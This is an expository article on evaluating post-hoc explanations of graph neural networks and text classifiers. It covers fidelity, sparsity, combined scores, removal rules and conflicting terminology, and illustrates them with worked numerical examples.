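# Evaluating explanations of graph and sequence models by fidelity and sparsity

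## What is being scored when an explanation is evaluated?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and makes a prediction about one node or the whole graph. Chemists use these networks to predict whether a molecule causes mutations, and researchers working with eBay have used them to detect fraudulent transactions. The network returns a class and a probability but gives no reason for them. An explainer tries to supply the reason afterwards by scoring how important each part of the input is to the trained model's prediction. The parts it selects (edges, nodes or, in a text, words) make up the explanation.

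*A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) sorted nearly forty explanation methods into families, and new ones were still appearing in 2026. People usually choose among them by fidelity and sparsity. Fidelity measures how the prediction changes when an evaluator deletes the explanation from the input, or keeps the explanation and deletes everything else. Sparsity measures how small the explanation is.

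### From a graph to a prediction

Cora, a common test dataset, contains 2,708 scientific papers and 5,429 citation links between them. Each paper is a node that belongs to one of seven classes and has a feature vector of 1,433 numbers recording which words occur in the paper. In node classification, the model predicts the class of a single node, here a paper, and that node is the target. In graph classification, the dataset is a collection of separate graphs, often molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and the model assigns one label to each graph.

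Both tasks rest on message passing. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, describe what a layer of the network does in three steps. The layer computes a message along every edge from the current vectors of the two nodes at its ends. Each node aggregates the messages from its neighbours, for example by averaging them. The layer then combines that aggregate with the node's own vector to produce a new one. In symbols,

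$$h_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\left(h_v^{(l-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}\{\mathrm{MSG}(h_u^{(l-1)}, h_v^{(l-1)}) : u \in N(v)\}\right)$$

where $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $l$ and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. At the start, the vector is simply the node's features. After the last layer a classifier turns it into a probability for each class. In graph classification the network first pools the vectors of all the nodes into one.

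In each layer, a node receives messages from its direct neighbours. Those messages include information the neighbours received in earlier layers, so after $k$ layers the node has information from up to $k$ hops away, and the features of nodes further out cannot affect its prediction. The neighbourhood within $k$ hops of the target node is its computation graph. Ying and colleagues based their method on the observation that the computation graph contains all the information the model uses for the target, so an explainer can ignore the rest of the graph.

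*GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022), a framework for comparing explainers on node classification, used networks of only two or three layers. But one of its datasets, Squirrel, has 217,073 links among 5,201 Wikipedia pages. In a graph that dense, there are still many edges within two or three hops of a node.

A text classifier takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, mixes information between the vectors, and outputs a probability for each class, such as positive or negative for a film review. In the transformers now widely used, any token can affect the result, so the entire text corresponds to a graph model's computation graph. An explanation is a subset of the tokens. Sequences of events, such as purchases on a bank card, can be treated the same way, with events as the tokens.

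### From a prediction to an explanation

In an invented example, a two-layer network assigns a paper to the class "neural networks" with probability 0.92, and the paper's computation graph has eight edges. An explainer returns a soft mask, which gives each edge an importance weight between 0 and 1: 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. Multiplying each edge by its weight keeps every connection but weakens it.

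Most people prefer a short list, so the soft mask is then converted into a hard mask, which marks each edge as included (1) or excluded (0). Keeping the two highest weights gives two ones and six zeros, and the two included edges form the explanation subgraph. A cut-off at 0.3 would also have included a third edge. The explanation therefore depends partly on the rule for selecting edges, which is separate from the explainer.

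The evaluator now runs the trained model twice more, once without the two edges and once with only those edges. Suppose the probability of "neural networks" drops from 0.92 to 0.35 in the first run and is 0.88 in the second. Both results support the explanation, because the model's answer depended on these edges and little else. Fidelity formalizes these two tests. It doesn't depend on how the explainer works, so the same score can rank very different methods.

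Explainers use soft masks because there are too many possible subgraphs to try them all. A graph with $M$ edges has $2^M$ candidates, as Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*. Continuous weights can instead be optimized by gradient descent. However, the weights can themselves act as a signal to the model, a known problem that *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) calls "introduced evidence". Masks with weights close to 0 or 1 reduce this problem.

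### How the main explainers get their scores

Nine methods recur in published comparisons. Saliency takes the gradient of the model's output with respect to each node's features and treats a large gradient as a sign of importance. It takes little compute, but where the output has levelled off, a problem called saturation, even a feature that matters a lot can have a gradient near zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) addresses this with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline input, such as all zeros, to the actual input. Where a method scores only nodes, Amara and colleagues give each edge the average score of its two ends, so they are partly evaluating that conversion.

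Occlusion deletes one edge at a time, reruns the model, records the change in the output, and restores the edge before deleting the next. If either of two edges is enough to produce the same output, deleting only one barely changes it, so both edges score near zero.

GNNExplainer (Ying et al.) learns a separate soft mask for each prediction. It multiplies the edges by the mask, runs the model, and adjusts the mask by gradient descent to keep the predicted class probable. Penalties discourage large masks and mid-range weights, and a threshold then removes the low weights. PGExplainer (Luo et al.) optimizes much the same objective, but it trains one small neural network on many predictions together. The network takes the vectors at an edge's two ends (plus the target's vector, in node classification) and outputs the edge's weight, so it can score new cases without retraining.

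SubgraphX, introduced in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021), works on whole subgraphs instead of single edges. It starts from the full graph and prunes nodes step by step, using a tree search that considers only connected subgraphs. It rates each candidate by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that here is a weighted average of how much the model's output changes when the subgraph joins different selections of the surrounding nodes.

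*Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) introduced RCExplainer to find counterfactual explanations rather than factual ones. Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *GNNX-BENCH*, define a factual explanation as the smallest subgraph that yields the original prediction by itself, and a counterfactual one as the smallest change to the graph that alters the prediction. According to *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023), RCExplainer approximates the model's decision regions with linear boundaries that many graphs share, then uses a second network to choose edges whose removal takes the graph across a boundary. It also has a parameter that balances the factual and counterfactual aims. Kosan and colleagues set this parameter to produce purely factual explanations when they compared RCExplainer with GNNExplainer and similar methods, so scores reported for RCExplainer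 can come from quite different settings.

The remaining two are baselines. Personalized PageRank scores edges with a random walk that keeps restarting at the target, which favours edges near the target and well connected to it. The random baseline gives each edge a random score between 0 and 1. Neither uses the trained model, so if an explainer with full access to the model does no better than they do, there is no evidence that the access helped.

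### Faithfulness, accuracy and plausibility

An explanation can be right because it identifies what the model used, which is called faithfulness, or because it identifies the true cause of the label, which is called accuracy against a ground-truth explanation. Suppose a classifier learned from film reviews in which nearly every mention of Cannes came with a good verdict. Given "A moving film, first shown at Cannes", it predicts "positive" almost entirely because of the word "Cannes". An explainer that returns "Cannes" is therefore faithful. But the reviewer expressed their verdict with "moving", so a benchmark that records the true cause of the label would mark "Cannes" wrong and "moving" right.

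An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. Most people would accept "moving", although it is wrong about the model. People can also be wrong about the world. A chemist may accept a nitro group as the reason a molecule is mutagenic because it so often is the reason, even when this particular molecule's label is due to something else. Luo and colleagues illustrate PGExplainer with mutagenic molecules in which it selects exactly that group, NO₂. Pictures like this are common in the literature and make the method look sensible, but on their own they don't show whether the network relied on the group.

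Papers define these terms differently, so anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check each definition. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) uses faithfulness and plausibility in the senses above. In *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026), plausibility means recovery of a ground-truth pattern, which is accuracy. *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (2025) reports both "predictive faithfulness" and "ground-truth faithfulness". *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) lists a fidelity measure that it calls explanation accuracy, which counts how often the model makes the same prediction from the explanation alone as from the whole graph.

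Mixing up these senses leads to wrong conclusions about explainers. On a synthetic dataset called BA-Reg 2, *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* reports scores for recovering the annotated pattern of 0.22 for Integrated Gradients and 0.72 for GNNExplainer, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A score of 0.22 is very poor accuracy, but it doesn't settle whether the explanation is faithful. Integrated Gradients may have misrepresented the model, or the model may have based its predictions on something other than the annotated pattern. Amara and colleagues raise this objection to planted ground truth in general, because it reflects how people built the labels, and a network can learn to predict those labels from other parts of the graph.

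The true explanation is rarely available outside synthetic data. Li and colleagues give this as the main drawback of accuracy measures, and only two datasets in *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* had the annotations needed to measure accuracy. Fidelity needs only the trained model, the input and the explanation, not annotations, so it works on any dataset. This is why it remains standard for real data. For example, *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) evaluates a new explainer by fidelity on ten real datasets, at several levels of sparsity.

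Fidelity is a proxy for faithfulness. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) describes a faithful explanation as one that contains all and only the elements responsible for the prediction. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups, either of which is enough for the model to predict "mutagenic". An explanation that contains only one of them reproduces the prediction, so it passes the first half of the fidelity test. It fails the second half, in which the explanation is deleted from the molecule, because the group it left out still causes the same prediction.

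### Explaining the model or explaining the label

Measuring fidelity also requires choosing a reference label, either the model's original prediction or the true label in the dataset. Amara and colleagues call this choice the focus of the explanation. Under the model focus, the evaluator checks whether the model still predicts the same class for the altered graph. Under the phenomenon focus, the evaluator checks whether the edit changes the model's agreement with the true label. The model focus suits debugging a fraud detector, while the phenomenon focus suits learning what fraud looks like.

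The same choice between the predicted and true class comes up earlier, when the explainer runs. GNNExplainer's objective contains a class label, and Ying and colleagues note that using the predicted class explains why the model predicted what it did, while using the true class shows how to make the model predict the desired class.

When the model is right, the predicted and true labels are identical, so the two focuses explain the same label. In their eBay study, Amara and colleagues explained only fraudulent transactions that the model had classified correctly, so one set of results applied to both focuses. On other graphs, their networks reached an accuracy of about 93% for Facebook pages and 80% for Cora, but 38% for Squirrel and 29% for Actor, a graph of film actors with five categories. The two focuses therefore refer to different labels for roughly seven in ten nodes on Actor.

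The phenomenon focus requires the true label, which any labelled test set provides, while accuracy against ground truth requires the true reason for the label, which hardly any real dataset has. The two are easy to confuse, partly because papers use "ground truth" for both true labels and true explanations. Under either focus, the score comes from running the trained model, so if a network is wrong about most of the actors, even an excellent score under the phenomenon focus is little evidence of why actors belong to their categories.

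## How are fidelity and sparsity calculated on a graph?

Calculating fidelity requires running the trained model three times for each target: on the full graph, on the graph without the explanation, and on the explanation alone. In an invented example, the model assigns a molecule with 20 atoms and 20 bonds to one of two classes, and an explainer selects the five bonds that form a ring. The model gives the predicted class a probability of 0.90 on the full graph, 0.30 without those five bonds, and 0.80 with only those five.

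Fid+ is the drop in probability after the removal, 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and higher is better. Fid− is the drop when only the explanation is left, 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, and lower is better. With $N$ targets, the evaluator averages the drops:

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(G_i)_{c_i} - f(G_i \setminus S_i)_{c_i}\right)$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(G_i)_{c_i} - f(S_i)_{c_i}\right)$$

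Here $G_i$ is the graph for target $i$ (in node classification, the node's computation graph), $S_i$ is the explanation, $G_i \setminus S_i$ is the graph with the explanation removed, and $f(\cdot)_c$ is the model's probability for class $c$. The reference class $c_i$ is the predicted class under the model focus and the true class under the phenomenon focus.

Amara and colleagues call an explanation necessary if the prediction changes without it, and sufficient if it leads to the original prediction by itself.

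### Probabilities or changed labels

The other common version ignores the size of the drop and counts the targets whose predicted class changes:

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+}_{\mathrm{label}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(G_i \setminus S_i) \neq \hat{y}(G_i)\right]$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{-}_{\mathrm{label}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(S_i) \neq \hat{y}(G_i)\right]$$

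In these formulas, $\hat{y}(\cdot)$ is the model's predicted class, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the bracketed condition holds and 0 otherwise. Without the ring bonds, the invented molecule's original class has a probability of 0.30 and the other class has 0.70, so the prediction changes and Fid+ is 1. With only the ring bonds, the prediction stays the same, so Fid− is 0. The explanation therefore gets perfect scores in this version, while its scores in the probability version were good but imperfect.

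Counting label changes ignores how much the predicted probability changes. With two classes, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as much as a drop from 0.99 to 0.01, and a drop from 0.99 to 0.51 doesn't count at all. The problem is worse with more classes. Cora has seven, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.20 would leave Fid+ at 0 if the other six classes shared the remaining 0.80 about equally, because the original class would still have the highest probability.

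The probability version doesn't show whether any decision changed. An average drop of 0.10 could mean that every prediction moved slightly, or that one in ten fell from about 1 to about 0 while the rest didn't change. The score also depends on the model's initial confidence. A probability that starts at 0.55 can fall by at most 0.55, so the same explainer can reach a higher Fid+ on a more confident model.

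Amara and colleagues consider counts better suited to classification and probabilities to regression, and they report counts. Yuan and colleagues report probabilities for SubgraphX, although their tasks are also classification. Both versions can be computed from the same three runs of the model, so there is little reason to publish only one.

### Signed and absolute differences

The probability formulas above keep the sign of each difference, so opposite changes can cancel in the average. If removing the explanation lowers the probability by 0.2 for one target and raises it by 0.2 for another, the signed differences are +0.2 and −0.2. They average to 0, the same as if removal never changed the probability. The absolute differences average to 0.2, the same as if removal lowered the probability by 0.2 every time.

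The sign of Fid+ is worth keeping. If the probability rises after the removal, the explainer had selected evidence against the predicted class, and an absolute value would reward that. Absolute values are safer for Fid−, because errors in opposite directions would otherwise cancel and look like perfect reproduction. The formulas published by Amara and colleagues instead treat both measures the same way, using signed differences when the reference is the true label and absolute differences when it is the predicted label.

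Using the signed value of Fid− instead of its absolute value can reverse a comparison between explanations. *GStarX* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an explainer that scores nodes by a game-theoretic value related to the Shapley value but sensitive to which nodes are connected. One test used MUTAG, a dataset of 188 molecules labelled as mutagenic or not. On one mutagenic molecule, GStarX selected only the oxygen atoms of the nitro groups. Their signed Fid− was −0.234, which means the model was more confident with these few atoms than with the whole molecule. The complete nitro groups, which chemists regard as the reason for mutagenicity, scored −0.143.

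Since lower is better, Zhang and colleagues rank their explanation above the chemists' one and infer that the oxygen alone is enough for the network's prediction. Absolute values reverse the ranking, because the probability from their explanation differs from the original by 0.234 and the probability from the chemists' explanation differs by only 0.143. The signed reading is reasonable for finding the strongest evidence for a class. But if the aim is to reproduce the model's output on the full molecule, a probability that is 0.234 too high is as much an error as one that is 0.234 too low.

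### Sparsity

Sparsity is one minus the share of the graph that the explanation contains:

$$\mathrm{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{|S_i|}{|G_i|}\right)$$

For the invented molecule, sparsity is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. The calculation doesn't use the model, and even an empty explanation has a sparsity of 1, so sparsity is informative only when considered together with fidelity.

Sparsity depends on what the evaluator counts. Yuan and colleagues count nodes, while Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a survey with experiments on citation networks, count edges. Sparsity also depends on which graph supplies the denominator. In node classification, an explanation with five edges has a sparsity of 0.75 when measured against a computation graph of 20 edges, but 0.999 when measured against all 5,429 edges in Cora.

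Sparsity also depends on whether it is averaged across graphs or calculated from all their edges pooled together. Suppose an explainer selects 5 edges from a graph with 10 edges and 5 from a graph with 100. The formula above averages the two sparsities, 0.50 and 0.95, to get 0.725. Pooling the edges first gives 1 − 10/110, or about 0.91, because the larger graph has most of the edges.

In some papers sparsity is a setting instead of a measurement. Amara and colleagues define it as the minimum percentage of edges to remove, so an explainer that returns very few edges can be sparser than the stated level. Which explainer ranks first depends partly on whether explainers have to meet such a limit and what form it takes.

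### Combining the two fidelities

An explainer can do well on Fid+ and badly on Fid−, or the reverse, so people who want a single ranking need to combine them. Amara and colleagues propose the characterization score, which is a weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−. Subtracting Fid− from 1 makes higher values better for both terms. A harmonic mean averages the reciprocals of its terms and then takes the reciprocal of the result:

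$$\mathrm{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\mathrm{Fid}^+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1-\mathrm{Fid}^-}}$$

The weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ add up to 1. Multiplying the top and bottom by $\mathrm{Fid}^+ (1-\mathrm{Fid}^-)$ turns this into

$$\mathrm{charact} = \frac{\mathrm{Fid}^+ (1-\mathrm{Fid}^-)}{w_+(1-\mathrm{Fid}^-) + w_-\mathrm{Fid}^+}$$

With equal weights, the invented molecule scores (0.60 × 0.90) / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.72. In the label-counting version, both terms are 1, so the score is also 1. The harmonic mean of 0.60 and 0.90 is close to their ordinary average of 0.75, but it differs much more when one term is poor. If removing the explanation has no effect, Fid+ is 0 and so is the characterization score, even if the explanation alone reproduces the prediction exactly, while the ordinary average would be 0.5.

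The weights let users favour one property. The molecule's score falls to 0.64 if necessity matters most and $w_+$ is 0.8, and rises to 0.82 if $w_+$ is 0.2.

In practice the score may depend mainly on Fid+. On ten real datasets, Amara and colleagues found that most explainers had a Fid− close to 0. Only Saliency, Occlusion and a baseline that ranks edges by their distance from the target had a Fid+ above 0.6 in any of four settings. When Fid− is near 0 for every explainer, the equal-weight score is close to 2Fid+ / (1 + Fid+), which ranks explainers in the same order as Fid+.

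The characterization score can also mislead when it is calculated from averages. In a hypothetical test with 100 targets, half the explanations are necessary but not sufficient, and the other half are sufficient but not necessary. Counting labels gives a Fid+ and a Fid− of 0.5 each, so the characterization score is 0.5, even though no explanation is both necessary and sufficient. To find out how many are both, an evaluator has to check each target before averaging.

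The characterization score takes no account of size. Zhang and colleagues build size into theirs, which they call harmonic fidelity or H-Fidelity. Their appendix starts by weighting each fidelity by a share of the graph. If $s$ is the share of nodes in the explanation, then

$$m_1 = \mathrm{Fid}^+ (1-s), \qquad m_2 = \mathrm{Fid}^- s$$

A large explanation can easily have a high Fid+, so the first weight reduces the credit for it. A small explanation has trouble reproducing the prediction, so the second weight reduces the penalty. Both quantities can range from −1 to 1. Zhang and colleagues rescale them to lie between 0 and 1, reverse the direction of $m_2$, and take the harmonic mean:

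$$\mathrm{H\text{-}Fidelity} = \frac{2}{\left(\frac{1+m_1}{2}\right)^{-1} + \left(\frac{1-m_2}{2}\right)^{-1}} = \frac{(1+m_1)(1-m_2)}{2+m_1-m_2}$$

The ring in the invented molecule contains 5 of the 20 atoms, so $s$ is 0.25. If removing the ring and keeping only the ring give the same probabilities as before, $m_1$ is 0.45, $m_2$ is 0.025, and H-Fidelity is 0.583.

That can't be compared directly with 0.72, because the scales are different. An explanation that has no effect on the prediction in either test scores 0.5. An empty explanation and the whole graph also score 0.5, because $m_1$ and $m_2$ are 0 in both cases. An explanation can't score above two-thirds unless its signed Fid− is negative, so nearly all the useful range lies between 0.5 and 0.67.

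To evaluate GStarX, Zhang and colleagues report each explainer's best H-Fidelity across eight sparsity levels on each dataset. The averages over six datasets are 0.573 for GStarX, 0.557 for SubgraphX, 0.493 for PGExplainer and 0.484 for GNNExplainer. These averages cover much of the available range, though the differences look small. On five of the six datasets, GNNExplainer scored below the 0.5 that an explainer would get for selecting nothing.

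The two combined scores can rank explanations differently. Suppose another explainer selects half of the invented molecule, with a Fid+ of 0.70 and a Fid− of 0.05. Its characterization score is higher than the ring's (0.81 against 0.72), but its H-Fidelity is lower (0.566 against 0.583). Both scores are valid, but H-Fidelity penalizes size, while the characterization score is meant for explanations whose size the evaluator has already fixed.

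### What "removing" means

All of these formulas contain a graph with something taken out, and there are several ways to take it out.

The evaluator can delete edges. Deleting a ring's bonds from a molecule leaves the ring's atoms in the graph, along with their features and their bonds to the side chains. In node classification, the target node also keeps its own features. If a network classifies a paper in Cora mostly by the paper's own words, deleting citation links barely changes the prediction, so every explainer that selects edges will have a low Fid+ and a low Fid− on that paper, however good its selection is.

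Deleting nodes removes more than deleting edges, because it also removes each node's features and every edge attached to it. If three side chains are attached to the ring, deleting its five atoms removes eight bonds and disconnects the side chains from each other. The score then reflects the loss of all eight bonds, though the explainer selected only five.

Yuan and colleagues set the features of the selected nodes to zero and leave the graph's structure unchanged, because graphs are very sensitive to structural changes such as removing nodes. When SubgraphX explains a node classification, they also leave the target node's features unchanged.

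Deleting nodes and setting their features to zero can have different effects in a graph convolutional network, a common type of graph neural network. The network multiplies the message between nodes $i$ and $j$ by $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d$ is a node's number of neighbours plus one for itself. If a target node has three neighbours with no other links, each neighbour's message has a weight of $1/\sqrt{4 \times 2}$, or 0.35. If the evaluator deletes two of the neighbours and recalculates the weights, the remaining neighbour's weight rises to $1/\sqrt{2 \times 2}$, or 0.50, which makes that neighbour more influential. If the evaluator sets the two neighbours' features to zero instead, the weight stays at 0.35.

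Zeroing a node's features also has drawbacks. The node can still receive messages from its neighbours in one layer and pass them on in the next, so it still connects them. Zero also isn't always a neutral value. In the eBay graph that Amara and colleagues used, the nodes for buyer accounts, payment tokens and addresses link transactions and already have all-zero feature vectors. Zeroing a shared payment token would therefore change nothing, and Fid+ would be 0 even if the token was the reason for the fraud prediction. Deleting the node could give a completely different result.

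A soft mask weakens edges instead of deleting them. *FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) works at a finer level than edges. It scores message flows, the routes that messages take through the layers of a network. A flow can't be removed by itself because other flows share its edges, so *FlowX* removes an edge from one layer and leaves it in the others. This cuts every flow that uses the edge at that layer. A three-layer network has three of these layer edges for each edge in the graph.

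### From an edge mask to a node mask

Some explainers score edges and others score nodes, so comparing them usually requires converting one kind of mask into the other. Yuan and colleagues evaluate GNNExplainer and PGExplainer by converting their edge masks into node masks, which include every node at either end of a selected edge.

The result depends on how the edges are arranged. In the invented molecule, five edges in a ring have five nodes, so the sparsity is 0.75 whether the evaluator counts edges or nodes. Five edges in a chain have six nodes, so the sparsity in nodes is 0.70. Five edges that share no nodes have ten, so it is 0.50. Scattered explanations therefore look larger than compact ones with the same number of edges. For the scattered edges, the evaluator also zeroes ten nodes instead of the ring's five, which will often increase the drop in the prediction. Yuan and colleagues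 observe that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer tend to select scattered edges, while SubgraphX always returns a connected subgraph.

SubgraphX has another possible advantage in this test. It calculates Shapley values by zeroing features, and one term in an exact Shapley value is the subgraph's effect when all the other nodes are present, which is the same drop that Fid+ measures. SubgraphX therefore optimizes something close to Fid+ under the same removal rule, whereas GNNExplainer and PGExplainer optimize weights on edges. On 50 molecules from BBBP, a dataset about whether compounds cross the blood-brain barrier, Yuan and colleagues report a Fid+ of 0.55 for SubgraphX, 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. The gap may well reflect better explanations, but without a second evaluation that deletes edges, nobody can tell how much of it comes from the shared rule.

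### Why two values of Fid+ may not be comparable

The table sets out how four papers define the measure that corresponds to Fid+, along with the unit they use for size.

| Paper | What the evaluator removes | What the evaluator measures | Unit of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara and colleagues | Edges | Changed labels, against the predicted or true class | Edges |
| Yuan and colleagues | Features of the selected nodes | Signed drop in probability | Nodes |
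| Zhang and colleagues | Selected nodes | Signed drop in probability | Nodes |
| Li, Yang and colleagues | The explanation subgraph | Signed drop in probability | Edges |

The ring in the invented molecule has a Fid+ of 1 or 0.60, depending only on what the evaluator measures. A different removal rule would also change the 0.30 used in the calculation, and a different unit of size could change which explanations the evaluator compares. If one paper reports 0.6 and another reports 0.4, the difference may have nothing to do with the explainers. The only safe way to compare two explainers is to run both through the same evaluation on the same trained model.

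### Names that clash

Terminology adds to the confusion, since the literature on graphs uses the same words for quantities that point in opposite directions.

"Fidelity" without a plus or minus usually means Fid+, as it does in the work of Yuan and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues. But *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* lists explanation accuracy as a fidelity measure, and this corresponds to 1 − Fid− computed from labels. An explanation can score 1 on explanation accuracy and 0 on Fid+.

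In work on counterfactual explanations, lower fidelity is better. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) defines fidelity as the share of nodes that keep their original prediction after the explainer has changed the graph, so a perfect counterfactual explainer scores 0. If the explainer deletes the five ring bonds, the invented molecule has a fidelity of 0 by this definition and a label-counting Fid+ of 1. Both values mean that the explainer succeeded in changing the prediction.

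"Inverse fidelity" has two meanings. Zhang and colleagues use it for the signed Fid−, which is the probability on the full graph minus the probability on the explanation. Li, Yang and colleagues subtract in the other direction and use accuracy against the true labels instead of probability. When an explanation loses information, the first is positive and the second is negative.

The accuracy version also lets newly correct predictions cancel out newly wrong ones. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 nodes correctly. Given only the explanations, it gets 10 of those 80 wrong and 5 of the other 20 right, so its accuracy is 75% and inverse fidelity, as Li, Yang and colleagues define it, is −0.05. Under the phenomenon focus, Amara and colleagues count every node whose prediction changes between right and wrong. Here that is 15 of the 100 nodes, so Fid− is 0.15.

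In GNNX-BENCH, Kosan and colleagues use "sufficiency" for the share of graphs whose factual explanation leads to the original prediction, so it should be high. It equals 1 − Fid− when Fid− is computed from labels, so the invented molecule scores 1. In work on text, "sufficiency" commonly refers to a drop in probability, which should be low.

GraphXAI, a library for testing explainers that Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2023) present in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, has a measure called graph explanation faithfulness. Despite its name, lower values are better. It compares the model's whole set of class probabilities on the full graph, $p$, with the set it produces from the explanation, $q$:

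$$1 - \exp\left(-\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. For the invented molecule, $p$ is (0.90, 0.10) and $q$ is (0.80, 0.20), which gives a score of 0.036, compared with a Fid− of 0.10. With more than two classes, the score can detect changes that Fid− misses. If the probabilities go from (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) to (0.80, 0.05, 0.15), the predicted class's probability stays the same and Fid− is 0, but the divergence-based score is 0.10.

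"Sparsity" has more than one meaning when the mask is soft. The formula for sparsity requires a yes-or-no selection. To measure how concentrated the scores are before any selection, Zhang and colleagues divide each score by the total, so that the results $\tilde{\phi}_i$ add up to 1, and calculate the entropy $-\sum_i \tilde{\phi}_i \ln \tilde{\phi}_i$. They call this entropy-based sparsity, although a lower value means a sparser explanation. On a synthetic dataset of 25-node graphs, GStarX averaged 2.14. The value would be 3.22 if all the nodes had equal scores, and 1.83 if a quarter of them had equal scores and the rest had zero.

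The soft mask from the invented citation example, with weights from 0.95 down to 0.05 on eight edges, has an entropy of 1.62, compared with 2.08 for equal weights. Its sparsity can also be measured by subtracting the average weight from 1, which gives 0.65. Keeping only the two highest weights gives an ordinary sparsity of 0.75. The entropy and average-based measures can disagree. A mask with a weight of 0.01 on every edge has an average-based sparsity of 0.99, but it also has the maximum entropy because it doesn't favour any edge.

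## How are the same properties measured on text and event sequences?

On text, the drops in probability that graph researchers call Fid+ and Fid− usually go by the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English datasets with supporting words or sentences marked by annotators, define them as

$$\mathrm{comp} = f(x)_c - f(x \setminus r)_c, \qquad \mathrm{suff} = f(x)_c - f(r)_c$$

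where $x$ is the text, $r$ is the explanation (often called a rationale in this field), and $c$ is the class the model predicted on the full text. Comprehensiveness is therefore the signed probability version of Fid+ under the model focus, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the same version of Fid−, and lower is better.

In an invented example, a classifier labels a 100-token film review "positive" with probability 0.95. An explainer selects ten tokens. The probability is 0.74 without them and 0.88 with only those ten, so comprehensiveness is 0.21 and sufficiency is 0.07.

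As on graphs, some evaluators ignore whether a difference is positive or negative. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) uses absolute differences for a model that rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. It also ranks words by the absolute value of their scores, so a word that lowers the rating can rank as high as one that raises it.

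### Averaging over several budgets

Most text explainers score every token, so the evaluator must decide how many to remove. DeYoung and colleagues propose either removing as many tokens as annotators marked on average in that dataset, or removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaging the drops. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

Suppose the drops for the invented review are 0.03, 0.12, 0.21, 0.28 and 0.32, which average 0.192. The formula in *ERASER* starts its sum at a zeroth step and divides by six. If the zeroth step means selecting no tokens, it adds nothing to comprehensiveness, and the score falls to 0.16. For sufficiency, it adds the drop on a text with no words, which does not depend on the explainer. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, divide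 by five.

Removing a given percentage of tokens also works differently on short and long texts. In *ERASER*, the average text length ranges from 16 tokens for e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to 4,761 for articles about clinical trials. One percent of a 4,761-token article is about 48 tokens. On a 16-token text, 1% and 5% are both less than one token, so whether the evaluator removes anything depends on the rounding rule.

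### Normalising by an empty input

Whether a drop of 0.21 is large depends on how far the probability could have fallen. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, compare it with the drop on an empty input, which they call the null difference. Writing $D$ for the null difference, their formulas simplify to

$$\mathrm{NormComp} = \frac{\max(0, \mathrm{comp})}{D}, \qquad \mathrm{NormSuff} = 1 - \frac{\max(0, \mathrm{suff})}{D}, \qquad D = f(x)_c - f(\varnothing)_c$$

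with both results limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.60 on an empty review, $D$ is 0.35 and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.21/0.35 = 0.60. If it gives 0.10 instead, $D$ is 0.85 and the same drop of 0.21 is worth only about 0.25. Normalised sufficiency is 0.80 in the first case and 0.92 in the second. Higher is now better for both.

Carton and colleagues encountered the problem in Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as personal attacks or not. Their classifier predicted "no attack" for an empty text. In the comment "makes sense . have a good one .", annotators had marked no words as evidence of an attack, and this empty explanation scored 0.971 out of 1 for sufficiency before normalisation. After normalisation, explanations in the no-attack class scored as barely more informative than an empty text. Normalisation also evened out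 comprehensiveness scores between supported and refuted claims in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, so the earlier gap was probably due to the model's default answer. A similar gap between positive and negative film reviews remained.

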